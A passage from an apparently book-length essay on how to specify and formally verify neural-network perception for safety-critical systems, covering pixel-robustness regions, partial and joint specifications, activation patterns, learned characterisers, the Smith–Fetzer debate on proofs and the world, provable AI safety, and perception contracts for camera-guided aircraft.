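This result looks somewhat worse than it is because distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel. If one pixel goes from white to black, the distance is already 1, so a digit shifted sideways by a single pixel counts as very far from the original. Geng and colleagues also measured distance by the square root of the summed squared changes, which depends less on any single pixel, but the provable regions were still much smaller than the gaps between real images.

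A benchmark called MetaRoom describes the change as a camera movement rather than a limit on each pixel, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know. Its networks assign one of 20 labels to indoor scenes, as a household robot might, and the verifier has to show that the label stays the same when the camera moves slightly. But the movements are only about a hundredth of a millimetre. The car in the braking example, at 15 metres per second, travels 50,000 times as far, half a metre, between video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart. MetaRoom doesn't support only the second view, because somebody did write a meaningful specification here, and the limits of the verifiers are probably a large part of why the movements are so small.

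### Requirements that cover part of the task

Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki argued in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019) that engineers who cannot write a complete specification should still write down some things that any correct detector must do, and use them in training, testing and operation. For instance, a detector should not report a pedestrian four metres tall, or one who moves 20 metres between two frames. Requirements can also concern the input. In an example from Seshia and colleagues, a network that detects cars should give the same answer when the car in the picture is shifted or enlarged.

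Such conditions catch real errors, and many are easy to state because they concern outputs with units, such as metres. But they are only necessary conditions. A network that never reports anybody satisfies all three, and even a long list of such conditions may not capture the whole requirement.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Boyue Caroline Hu, Salay, Czarnecki, Marsha Chechik and colleagues proposed a way to choose which changes to an image a network should withstand. Their principle is that a change that doesn't affect a person's decision should not affect the network's. They applied eight kinds of change, such as blur and altered brightness, and used answers from about 2,000 people to find how strong each change could be before human recognition suffered. The network has to keep its answer, or its accuracy, for changes up to that limit. They checked 13 existing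 image classifiers against these requirements and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

This makes the limit much less arbitrary, because it is based on measurements of people instead of being an ε that happens to work for the verifier. People can usually still recognise a street scene when it is much darker, for example. But the ranges of change that people tolerate are much larger than the regions verifiers usually handle, and the team tested the classifiers rather than proving that they complied. Each requirement still starts from an existing image and covers only the kinds of change that somebody thought to include. Human performance is also a questionable standard for a car, because people fail to see pedestrians in dark clothing at night, and a manufacturer would hardly want to accept the same failure in a braking system.

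### Joint specifications for keypoints

Sometimes the task can be restated so that at least the output has an exact requirement. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, study a network that finds 23 marked points on a parked aeroplane in a camera image. A second program uses these points and the aeroplane's known shape to calculate its position and orientation relative to the camera. An engineer can specify how accurate that calculation has to be. In the loosest version of the requirement, the orientation may be wrong by up to 10 degrees about each axis and the position by up to 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. Luo and Liu use a linear approximation to convert these limits into limits on the errors of the 23 points.

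Earlier methods gave each point a limit of its own, which wastes much of the tolerance. Suppose the calculation only needs the distance between the nose and the tail in the image to be right within 4 pixels. If e₁ and e₂ are the two horizontal errors, the requirement is

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ 4

Guaranteeing this with the same limit for each point requires that neither error exceed 2 pixels. If both points shift 3 pixels to the right, the distance between them is still exactly right, but the result fails the separate limits. It satisfies a joint specification, which uses the inequality itself.

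The verifier encloses the network's possible outputs for a given set of images and searches that enclosure for a combination of points that breaks the joint limits. Luo and Liu tested this on 200 photographs to which they had added objects such as people and vehicles. With one object beside the aeroplane and the loosest limits, they proved 99.5% of cases, compared with 47.5% for the earlier method. When they halved the limits, their method still proved 99.0%, while the earlier one proved none. At a tenth of the original limits, they proved only 10.3%, although random testing found no violation in 88.7% of cases. They attribute the gap to the looseness of the enclosure. Cases in which objects covered part of the aeroplane were also harder to prove. With four such objects and the loosest limits, the method proved 51.6% of cases, although testing found no violations.

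The output condition Q is now meaningful because it follows from what the rest of the system needs. The input condition P has improved much less. Each set of images consists of one original photograph, up to four altered copies and all the blends between them. If one copy shows a person standing to the left of the aeroplane and another shows a person to the right, the blends contain two half-transparent people rather than one solid person walking from left to right. The proof covers infinitely many images, but most of them are blends that no camera would record, and it leaves out the ordinary images that a camera at the airport would record a second later.

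The same method is harder to apply to the pedestrian brake. An aeroplane of a known type has a fixed shape, so the 23 points have correct positions in every photograph of it. A pedestrian's outline changes when they bend, carry an umbrella or push a pram, and the brake first has to determine whether anyone is there.

### Activation patterns

Since nobody can write P over the pixels, some researchers try to write it over quantities that the network has already computed. Geng and colleagues use the pattern of active and inactive units. A ReLU unit is active if its output is above zero. For each digit they run all the training images of that digit through the network and look for units that are almost always active or almost always inactive. The list of these units and their usual states is the activation pattern for the digit, and it can replace the region around an image in the specification:

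for all x that follow the pattern for 1, class(x) = 1

The statement is fully formal because a verifier can express "this unit is active" as an inequality. It is also easier to prove than most because the verifier never has to split a unit in the pattern into active and inactive cases.

How many images the pattern covers depends on what "almost always" means. If a unit has to behave the same way for every training image of the digit, few units qualify and nearly all new images follow the pattern. If 90% agreement is enough, many more units qualify, and fewer new images follow the pattern because each has to match all of those units.

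| Agreement required among training images of "1" | Test images of "1" that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At 100% the pattern is too loose, and the team could construct inputs that follow the patterns of two digits at once. At 99% they proved that no such input exists for any pair of digits. They also proved that every input that follows the 99% pattern for 1 is labeled 1, however far it is from any training image. That pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, while regions around training images cover 0%. The team calls the pattern a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit.

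These numbers are striking, but they concern the digit 1, whose images vary less than those of other digits, in a network with a few layers of 256 units. CIFAR-10 was much harder, and no pattern with 100% agreement existed there. The team combined patterns with regions around seven images that the network was known to misclassify after small changes. With 90% agreement and the widest regions, where each pixel could change by up to 0.12, they obtained proofs for three of the seven. Each proof ruled out only one wrong label, such as "truck" for a particular image of a ship.

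Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, try to widen a pattern's coverage by removing its units one at a time and keeping each removal if the verifier can still complete the proof. New images match a pattern more easily when it has fewer units. On a network for aircraft collision avoidance, this raised the pattern's coverage of one advisory's inputs from 26% to 32%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate which units matter but could not verify the resulting patterns, because no available verifier could handle the network.

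The more serious weakness is that the pattern comes from the network under examination, so the proof shows only that the network is consistent with itself. If somebody had swapped the labels 1 and 7 in all the training data, the network would learn the swapped labels and develop regular patterns for them, and the same kind of proof could succeed. Only the comparison with labelled test images would reveal the mistake, and that comparison is a measurement, not a proof. The proof also doesn't exclude meaningless images that happen to follow the pattern, and it gives no guarantee for the 16% of real 1s that don't follow it.

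### Learned characterisers and concepts

Cheng and colleagues examined a network from Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face there. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" can be written as an inequality on the output. For "the road bends to the right", they used images that people had labelled yes or no, and trained a second, small network to reproduce those labels. They call this classifier an input property characteriser.

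The characteriser doesn't look at the image. It reads the numbers in one of the last layers of the Audi network. Write n for those numbers, h(n) for the characteriser's answer and g(n) for the output that the remaining layers calculate from n. The specification becomes

for all n in S, h(n) = "bends right" ⇒ g(n) is not "far left"

where S is a set of possible values of n. The verifier then only has to deal with the last few layers and the characteriser, however large the rest of the network is. If the statement holds, no image whose n lies in S can break the rule, because the output depends on the image only through n.

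The proof would usually fail if S contained everything the earlier layers could produce. So the team recorded the values of n on images from a section of the German A9 motorway and bounded S by the smallest and largest recorded value of each unit and, in some cases, of the difference between neighbouring units. A runtime monitor in the car has to raise a warning whenever n leaves S, because the proof then no longer applies.

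With this method they proved that the network does not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend, provided that n stays in S and the characteriser is always correct. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on, which would also take the car off the road. They suspect a limitation of the network itself. For other conditions, they could not even train a reliable characteriser. The one for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the last layers keeping only the information needed for the network's output, which apparently did not include those vehicles.

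*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) replaces the specially trained characteriser with CLIP, an existing model trained on a huge number of captioned images. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a phrase match. The team learned a mapping from an image classifier's internal values to CLIP's, so a specification can use ordinary words. For instance, it might require that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". A verifier can check this over a region of internal values, as in the Audi case.

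This method doesn't require labelling a new set of images for every concept, and a safety engineer can read the specification. It has been demonstrated on a classifier with ten categories. But it relies on two learned components to connect words to images. CLIP may associate "wheels" with roads and car parks as well as with wheels, and the mapping from one model to the other is only approximate. A comparison between wheels and ears is also much simpler than "there is a pedestrian in the lane within 25 metres", which depends on where things are as well as on what is in the picture.

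### If a learned model defines the concept, who verifies that model?

An obvious objection is that these proposals are circular. Engineers would not need the proof if they could trust a learned model to recognise a right-hand bend or a pedestrian. Without that trust, the proof depends on a definition that may be wrong in just the cases that matter. Verifying the characteriser would require the specification of right-hand bends that engineers lacked to begin with. Ladner and colleagues report that the specification language introduced for the 2026 competition can include several networks in one statement, so notation is no longer the obstacle, but engineers would still need a reason to believe such a statement.

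The best reply is that nobody has to prove the characteriser correct. Every formal specification depends at some point on human judgement and observation. Here that judgement takes the form of labels, and engineers can measure how well the characteriser agrees with them. The characteriser's task is also easier than the Audi network's, because it answers one yes-or-no question while the network has to find a path.

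Missing a bend is the characteriser's more dangerous mistake, because the proof then doesn't cover that case. Reporting a bend on a straight road only gives the verifier extra cases to cover, which makes the proof harder but not wrong. Engineers can therefore adjust the characteriser to report a bend whenever there is any doubt. But if it always reports one, the specification becomes "never steer far left", which no useful network satisfies.

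Cheng and colleagues calculate how far the guarantee holds when the characteriser is imperfect. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, as long as the network gave safe outputs for any bends that the characteriser missed in the training data. This probability can look reassuring when the condition is rare, even if the characteriser often misses it. Suppose a pedestrian is in range in one frame out of 10,000, and the characteriser misses half of those frames. Then γ is 0.00005 and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.995%, even though the proof leaves out half of the frames with pedestrians. A more useful measure is the share of pedestrian frames that the characteriser misses, which is 50% in this example.

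The reply also requires the characteriser and the network to fail on different images, but in the Audi experiment both depend on the same earlier layers. If those layers fail to preserve the evidence of a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark hedge, neither the characteriser nor the rest of the network detects the pedestrian in n. The proof remains valid, but the car doesn't brake. A characteriser with its own camera input, trained separately on different data, would be less likely to make the same mistake. However, the verifier would then have to analyse both entire networks together, starting from the pixels, which is far beyond what current verifiers can do for a network of the size that Audi used.

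## Third view: no proof about any software reaches the world

On 5 October 1960 the American missile warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack on the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back. The people who met to assess the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a strike. The station used neither a neural network nor a camera, and the false alarm happened because its designers had not predicted an echo from the moon.

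Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox, tells this story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He thinks a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. If he is right, the trouble with pedestrian detectors has little to do with networks or vision. A proof concerns a mathematical model, and no proof can show that the model fits the world.

### Smith on programs, models and the world

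Every program depends on a simplified model of the world, because nobody could calculate with a model that included everything. Many traffic lights treat a car as a quantity of metal above a detector in the road, and a bicycle often contains too little metal to change them. Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got a green light, because the tractor moved more slowly than the model assumed. A program that changes traffic lights or injects a drug acts on real roads and patients, including everything about them that its model omits.

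The program therefore has to fit the model, and the model has to fit the world. Logicians have a precise theory of the first relationship, but Smith argues that nobody has a theory of the second. A proof of correctness covers only the first, because the program and its specification both use the model's terms. If a specification for the Thule program had covered missiles but left out the moon, the program could have met it and still raised the alarm. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result of such a proof "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

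A specification can also fail to capture what its author wanted. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Its author proves it correct, tries it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The author adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14, which also meets the specification. Everyday objects are even harder to specify. A contract for a refrigerator might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a volume of half a cubic metre and a power use below 200 watts, and a cold plastic bag could meet those terms. A good refrigerator would violate the contract if somebody unplugged it or put a hot toaster inside.

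Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator is also built from a model. When Borg and colleagues ran SMIRK in a driving simulator, they could find out how it handled simulated pedestrians, but not whether real pedestrians look and move the same way. That requires observing people on real streets.

Smith still thought proofs were useful, mostly because writing one forces people to state their model, and they often find bugs in the process. In 1985 he also complained that proofs covered programs of at most a few hundred lines. Engineers have since verified a whole operating system kernel, but his main argument doesn't depend on the size of the program.

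### Fetzer's stronger claim

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, went further in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory. People can prove things about an algorithm by reasoning alone because it is an abstract structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that anyone who offers a proof as a guarantee of what a computer will do has confused the algorithm with the running program.

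Fetzer was criticizing Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had called programming an exact science because all the consequences of running a program can be deduced from its text. The logician Jon Barwise quoted the same passage in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), and a reader pointed out that he had dropped Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that even with those words restored, the answer depended on what Hoare meant by "environment". If he meant the physical environment, Fetzer's objection was right. If he meant a mathematical model of it, the proof was possible, but only as useful as the model was accurate.

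Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that researchers had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and circuits. Fetzer replied in the same issue that they had conflated two kinds of verification. He argued that only relative verification applies to physical systems and that, unlike absolute verification, it is never conclusive.

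Taken literally, Fetzer's claim that proofs about physical machines are impossible is too strong. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes it with a specification that is true whatever happens. Every program on every real machine meets that specification, and the proof takes one step. The guarantee has no practical value, but the example changes the question from whether such proofs are possible to which specifications allow them and how useful those specifications are.

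The more modest version of Fetzer's argument is hard to dispute, and his opponents mostly didn't dispute it. In *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), a bad-tempered exchange on an internet discussion group, Fetzer said he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Martin, his critic, replied with textbook passages from 1982 and 1985 that had already acknowledged the gap between a proof and a machine. Donald Good, who wrote the 1985 passage, and Nancy Leveson were among the ten people who had signed the letter against Fetzer. The blogger egdaylight quotes a later column in which Leveson writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is close to what Smith had said.

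The two sides agreed on the logic but disagreed about how much it mattered. Three of Fetzer's other critics, Bevier, Young and a different Smith, gave the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on. They conceded that a physical gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function, but thought the difference too small to matter. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that the objection would apply equally to physics. Newton's laws are a mathematical model that is inaccurate for electrons and black holes but accurate enough to land a person on the moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer has a case only against people who believe a proof makes testing unnecessary.

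This reply also shows a weakness in the third view. The argument applies to every bridge, orbit and circuit, so it cannot explain why car makers find it so much harder to prove anything useful about vision systems.

### Provable safety for AI

A similar argument arose in 2024 over proposals to prove that powerful AI systems are safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model. The paper grades each part by how much assurance it provides, so a project can improve one part before perfecting the others. In the braking example, the world model would contain the assumptions about brakes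 and pedestrians, and the safety specification would forbid a collision.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is close enough to the real world. He would rather people spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking whether it would. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks that networks with billions of parameters are far larger than verifiers can handle.

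Moving the problem may still be worth doing. Engineers can inspect a written world model, compare its predictions with measurements and argue about what it leaves out, which they can't do with unwritten assumptions. If someone at Thule had been required to list everything in the sky that could return a radar signal, they might have included the moon, but no proof would have added it if they had forgotten.

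The difficulty of a proof depends largely on what people want to prove. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested that DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order, should have to verify that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, with about two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can take years to cause harm. Simulating a human body would also require accurate starting data. Google scientists worked for years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

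Even a correct proof about a synthesiser would cover only its design. A buyer would still have to check that the physical machine has exactly the circuits in the design, and keep checking for as long as anyone could tamper with it. A chatbot's users could not make this check, because the program runs on someone else's computers.

Space engineers already work within similar limits. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its guarantees concerned internal bugs, and the engineers had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* attributes around a fifth of the risk to software. At those rates, perfect software would reduce the number of failures in every 100 missions from about 50 to 40, which is a large benefit for one technique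 but still leaves most of the failures.

Defenders of provable safety reply that the critics have chosen an impossible specification. Proving that a synthesiser never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body, because the program only has to compare one string of letters with others. This answer is good but incomplete, because biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list and how different a sequence must be before the machine may make it. A proof about the program can't establish whether they chose well.

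The defenders also point out that engineers can design new systems with proof in mind instead of trying to verify existing ones, and can require a powerful AI to supply a proof with every design or action it proposes. A small, trusted program then checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. Critics accept that AI will help with proofs but doubt that it will help as much with world models, which human experts have already spent decades on.

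Another reply concerns physics. The known laws cover practically everything that happens at everyday energies, so in principle a world model has firm foundations. Nor does a proof always require a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting point and moving at speed v. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

By the laws of motion E stays constant if nothing else acts on the weight. The first term is never negative, so ½kx² can't exceed E, and

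|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

at every moment from now on. If E is 0.5 joules and k is 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from rest, and nobody has to calculate where it will be next week. The stopping-distance proof for the brake works in much the same way.

But the bound fails if somebody pushes the weight, and physics can't rule out a push. Engineers also seldom derive a material's behaviour from fundamental laws. They measure it, usually for one application at a time, and use approximations that work there. The figure of 6 metres per second squared for the car's brakes would come from a test track. Knowing the physical laws that govern a wet leaf doesn't help the manufacturer predict how many leaves will be on the road.

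The difficulty arises even when a program interacts only with other software. A programmer might prove that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because the program controls both motors. To prove that the same program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a description of every server the program might contact, including faults nobody has found yet, but most of that software lies outside the programmer's model.

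### Why people trust verified compilers and railway signals

People trust some verified programs more than others, and their experience with them suggests that they are right. If no proof about software could establish anything about the world, they ought to distrust all verified programs equally.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C source code into instructions for a processor, and its developers proved that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Paulson mentions a study that found bugs in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover, and says that bugs do not seem to turn up in verified code. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, the kernel's speed, how the kernel works with other software, and whether the verified functions do what people wanted. Both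 systems have the gap that Smith described, but it is small enough for engineers to list most of what lies in it.

Barwise had already suggested why in 1989. He thought models of computers were in better shape than most models in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand them fairly well. He was much less confident about models of a computer's users and surroundings. He wrote that modelling the computer, or even the solar system, is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Smith thought modelling was most likely to succeed, at least partly, in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd had called systematic domains, such as warehouse inventories, where people have already settled which objects and properties count.

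A compiler deals with something unusual, hardware that is built to match a description. The processor's designers write down what each instruction should do, and the manufacturer makes millions of chips to match, treating any chip that departs from the description as faulty. Pedestrians vary in shape and clothing and weren't built to match a description, so if they don't fit a model, the model is wrong.

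Railway signalling shows that engineers can create such an interface even for heavy objects outdoors. Equipment called an interlocking prevents signallers from sending two trains onto the same piece of track. On many railways the track is divided into sections, and a small current flows along the rails of each one to hold a switch closed. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, the current bypasses the switch, and the switch opens. The interlocking's program receives one signal for each section, "clear" or "occupied", so it doesn't need to recognise a train. A broken rail or a power cut also opens the switch, so most faults register as "occupied" and the signals stop the traffic.

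A specification can use these signals directly to require that, if a section is occupied, no signal may admit another train to it. Ten sections have only 1,024 combinations of clear and occupied, so engineers can examine every one. The proof still depends on the assumption that "clear" means there is no train, which is sometimes false because rust or crushed leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails. But this is one assumption about one mechanism, so engineers can measure how often it fails, clean the rails and add a second detector that counts axles.

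The pedestrian brake has no equivalent of the track circuit, because nobody designed pedestrians to produce a particular signal in a camera. Testing covers this kind of interface poorly. A driver who takes a car around the block can guess how it will handle on a hill, but Paulson says software is more like a car that drives beautifully and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

This answer supports only part of the third view. Every proof about the physical world rests on premises that somebody has to check by observation, and a perfect verifier would not change that. But vision is so much harder than signalling because it needs more of these premises and they are more obscure, largely because nobody can write down how the world produces images. This explanation is close to the second view. Even Thule fits the second view quite well, because working out from an echo whether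 a missile is coming is a problem of perception, although the program was not learned and the sensor was a radar.

Perception can't account for all of Smith's cases. He describes another alarm in which an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a computer that then happened to take over from the main one. In a third, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of missiles. A tape and a digital count are about as simple as interfaces get, and both let false information through. Simple interfaces therefore narrow the gap between the software's inputs and the world, and make it easier to monitor, without closing it.

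When engineers can't simplify a camera's interface, they can sometimes change the place where it works. Some driverless metros have doors along the platform edge that keep people off the track and signal whether they are shut, so the train's software doesn't need a definition of a person for that purpose. The country roads SMIRK is meant for have no such barriers, and its makers can't add them everywhere people walk.

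## Fourth view: compliance can be proved for the whole system

Car makers can't control every road, but they decide how a vehicle steers and brakes, and they can measure how it moves. People who hold the fourth view use this knowledge to state the requirement for the whole vehicle, in terms of positions and speeds. The requirement not to hit a pedestrian already has this form, and it involves pixels only when someone tries to specify the network separately. If engineers can prove that the vehicle stays safe whenever the network's estimates are roughly right, they may not have to define which images show a pedestrian.

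Researchers often try out this idea on an aircraft that taxis along a runway guided by a camera. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line, and a program steers it back. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, express the requirement as a limit on the true distance from the line. If e is that distance and B is the limit, the aircraft must always satisfy

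|e| ≤ B

This formula has no terms for paint, light or a camera, and an inspector could check with a tape measure whether an aircraft had met it.

### How wrong the network can safely be

Let e be positive when the aircraft is to the right of the line. The network reports e + d, where d is its error. At each step the steering program removes a fraction k of the reported distance, and wind or a bump pushes the aircraft sideways by w. The next distance is

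e_next = e − k(e + d) + w

Suppose that d is never larger than r in either direction, that w is never larger than W, and that k lies between 0 and 1. Collecting the terms in e gives (1 − k)e − kd + w, so

|e_next| ≤ (1 − k)|e| + kr + W

If the aircraft starts the step within B, it also ends the step within B as long as (1 − k)B + kr + W ≤ B. This simplifies to

r ≤ B − W/k

The next step then starts under the same condition, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

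With B = 5 metres, k = 0.5 and W = 0.5 metres, r can be as large as 4 metres, which is a very large error for an aircraft that has to stay within 5 metres of the line. In the worst case, the aircraft is 5 metres to the right and the network reports 1 metre. The program moves the aircraft left by half the reported distance, to 4.5 metres, and a gust pushes it back to 5. If the network had reported 0.8 metres, the aircraft would have ended up at 5.1 metres, outside the limit.

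The tolerance depends on the steering as well as on the network. With k = 0.2 the largest safe error falls to 2.5 metres, and with k = 0.1 even a perfect estimate only just keeps the aircraft on its strip. Engineers can therefore relax the accuracy required of the network by improving the steering, a short program that they know how to verify. The proof doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network, because the network enters the calculation only through r.

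A real aircraft also has a heading, and it keeps drifting sideways after the wheels turn. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the usual test case in full. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and may start up to 10 metres from the line and up to 10 degrees off course. The program sets the steering angle once per second from the estimated position and heading. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the line for 16 seconds. The algebra above is not enough for this case, so engineers use reachability tools, which calculate a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach.

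### Perception contracts

The limit on d is a simple perception contract, a stated relation between the true state and the network's estimate that is enough to prove the whole system safe. Mitra and colleagues note that one limit for every position can be too restrictive. In the example, the aircraft stays within 5 metres whenever its reported distance lies between 2e − 9 and 2e + 9. On the centre line, the report may be wrong by up to 9 metres in either direction. When the aircraft is near the edge, 5 metres to the right, any report from 1 to 19 metres to the right is safe, so the network mainly has to get the side right. A network that reports 8 metres when the true distance is 1 metre violates the 4-metre limit but satisfies this looser contract.

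Engineers build a contract from data. They pair each true position with the network's estimate, which is easy in a simulator because the simulator sets the aircraft's position. Then they look for a relation that covers as many of these pairs as possible and still allows a safety proof for the rest of the system. In some versions, an optimiser searches for the relation and accepts only candidates for which the proof works. The result can be a formula, a decision tree or a small neural network. Researchers have used the method for lane keeping in simulated cars and farm robots, for camera-guided landing and for aircraft flying in formation.

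The method can also help set an operational design domain. Engineers start with a wide range of conditions and try to find a contract that fits the data and permits the proof. If they fail, they remove some conditions and try again. In a landing study, this procedure produced ranges of daylight and sun angle in which the system was safe. This is better than guessing the boundary, but a sun angle counts as safe only because the estimates recorded at that angle fitted the contract.

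For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues instead left out the camera and the network, let the estimates take any value, and calculated which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft on the runway. This gives developers a requirement for the network before they have trained one. It is the weakest possible requirement, because it excludes only sequences that could lead to a violation.

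### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

A single image can violate a contract that allows no exceptions, and a trained network will probably receive such an image eventually. In another taxiing study that Mitra and colleagues describe, Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway.

The analysis starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each answer for each true class of position. These frequencies serve as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current state. The rest of the chain comes from the known steering program and the aircraft's motion. A program called a probabilistic model checker then uses the chain to calculate the chance that the aircraft ever goes too far from the line.

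Suppose, for illustration, that in each second an aircraft near the centre has a 10% chance of being blown close to an edge. It then returns to the centre within a second if the network reports the correct side, and otherwise leaves the runway. Suppose also that in tests the network reported the wrong side for 2 of 1,000 images taken near an edge. An aircraft that starts at the centre spends on average about 1.37 of the next 16 seconds near an edge, so its chance of leaving the runway is about 1.37 × 0.002, or 0.27%. But two errors are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to about 0.72%, which would raise the chance of leaving the runway to almost 1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate intervals so that the result reflects how much data they had.

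The chain also treats each image as independent of the others. Suppose the aircraft only leaves the runway after two wrong answers in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of two errors on a given pair of consecutive images would be 4 in a million. But if low sun caused the first error, the sun will still be low a second later, so the true probability could be close to 2 in 1,000. Mitra and colleagues list using sequences of images instead of single images among the open problems.

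Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray adapted the method to object detectors and tried it on a car that meets a pedestrian in a city. They used separate confusion matrices for different distances instead of a single error rate. This matters for an emergency brake because a pedestrian missed at 80 metres will appear in many more images before the car arrives, but one missed at 20 metres may not.

### Geometric models of the camera

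Fitted contracts and confusion matrices come from recorded images and prove nothing about any others. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, object to such methods for that reason and prefer to model the camera itself, using geometry that engineers worked out long before neural networks became standard in image recognition.

A model of the camera makes it possible to write the statement that was missing for images. Let S be the set of states of the world in which the network has to work, g(s) the set of images a camera could take in state s, and λ(s) the true value of the quantity the network estimates. The requirement that Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, wrote down is

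for all s in S and all x in g(s), |f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ ε

The formula requires the network's output to be within ε of the true value for every state and every image that the state can produce. It starts with the state, which determines the true value, so nobody has to work out what an image shows. This uses the gap in the argument that a specification for perception must itself be a perfect detector.

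Yang and Rinard applied the formula to a flat road with three painted lines under a black sky. The network takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels and estimates the camera's sideways position and viewing angle. The position can vary over about 4 metres (80 units of 5 centimetres) and the angle over 120 degrees. g calculates each pixel's brightness by following a straight ray from the pixel to the road or sky and taking the brightness at that point.

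There are infinitely many camera positions, so the algorithm, called Tiler, divides them into 960,000 tiles, each measuring 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. For each tile, it calculates the range of brightness that every pixel can have, and a verifier finds the range of outputs the network can produce from images within those ranges. If the true position in one tile is between 10 and 10.1 units and the output is between 9 and 12, the error there can't exceed 2 units.

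Yang and Rinard proved that, over all the tiles, the position estimate is never wrong by more than 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle estimate is never wrong by more than 7.13 degrees. The largest errors they found by sampling were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the proved limits are fairly tight. If the network on the taxiing aircraft had a proved error limit of 63 centimetres, it would easily satisfy the 4-metre contract. The proof would then cover the whole loop, from the aircraft's position, through the camera, network and steering program, to the aircraft's next position.

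The ranges of brightness also serve as a runtime monitor that rejects any image outside all of them. It accepted all 1,000 images that Yang and Rinard generated from their model. It rejected 1,000 images with random noise in every pixel and another 1,000 that showed a wider road. This is good evidence that the monitor detects images the model doesn't cover. But real cameras also produce noise, so a monitor this strict might reject nearly every image on a real road. Adding noise or weather to the model would enlarge the set of images to check. Dividing one more quantity, such as the height of the sun, into 100 steps would increase the number of tiles from 960,000 to 96 million.

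Santa Cruz and Shoukry used geometry to model a landing aircraft's camera in a form that existing verifiers can handle directly. Their runway consists of two straight edges, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. A pixel is white if the image of an edge crosses one of the pixel's four sides, and black otherwise. After a change of coordinates, testing for a crossing requires only sums, multiplication by fixed numbers, and absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), they could write the whole camera as a ReLU network and choose every weight by hand. They attached it to the front of the network that controls the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's position as its input, so a verifier can handle "for every position in this region" as an ordinary input condition.

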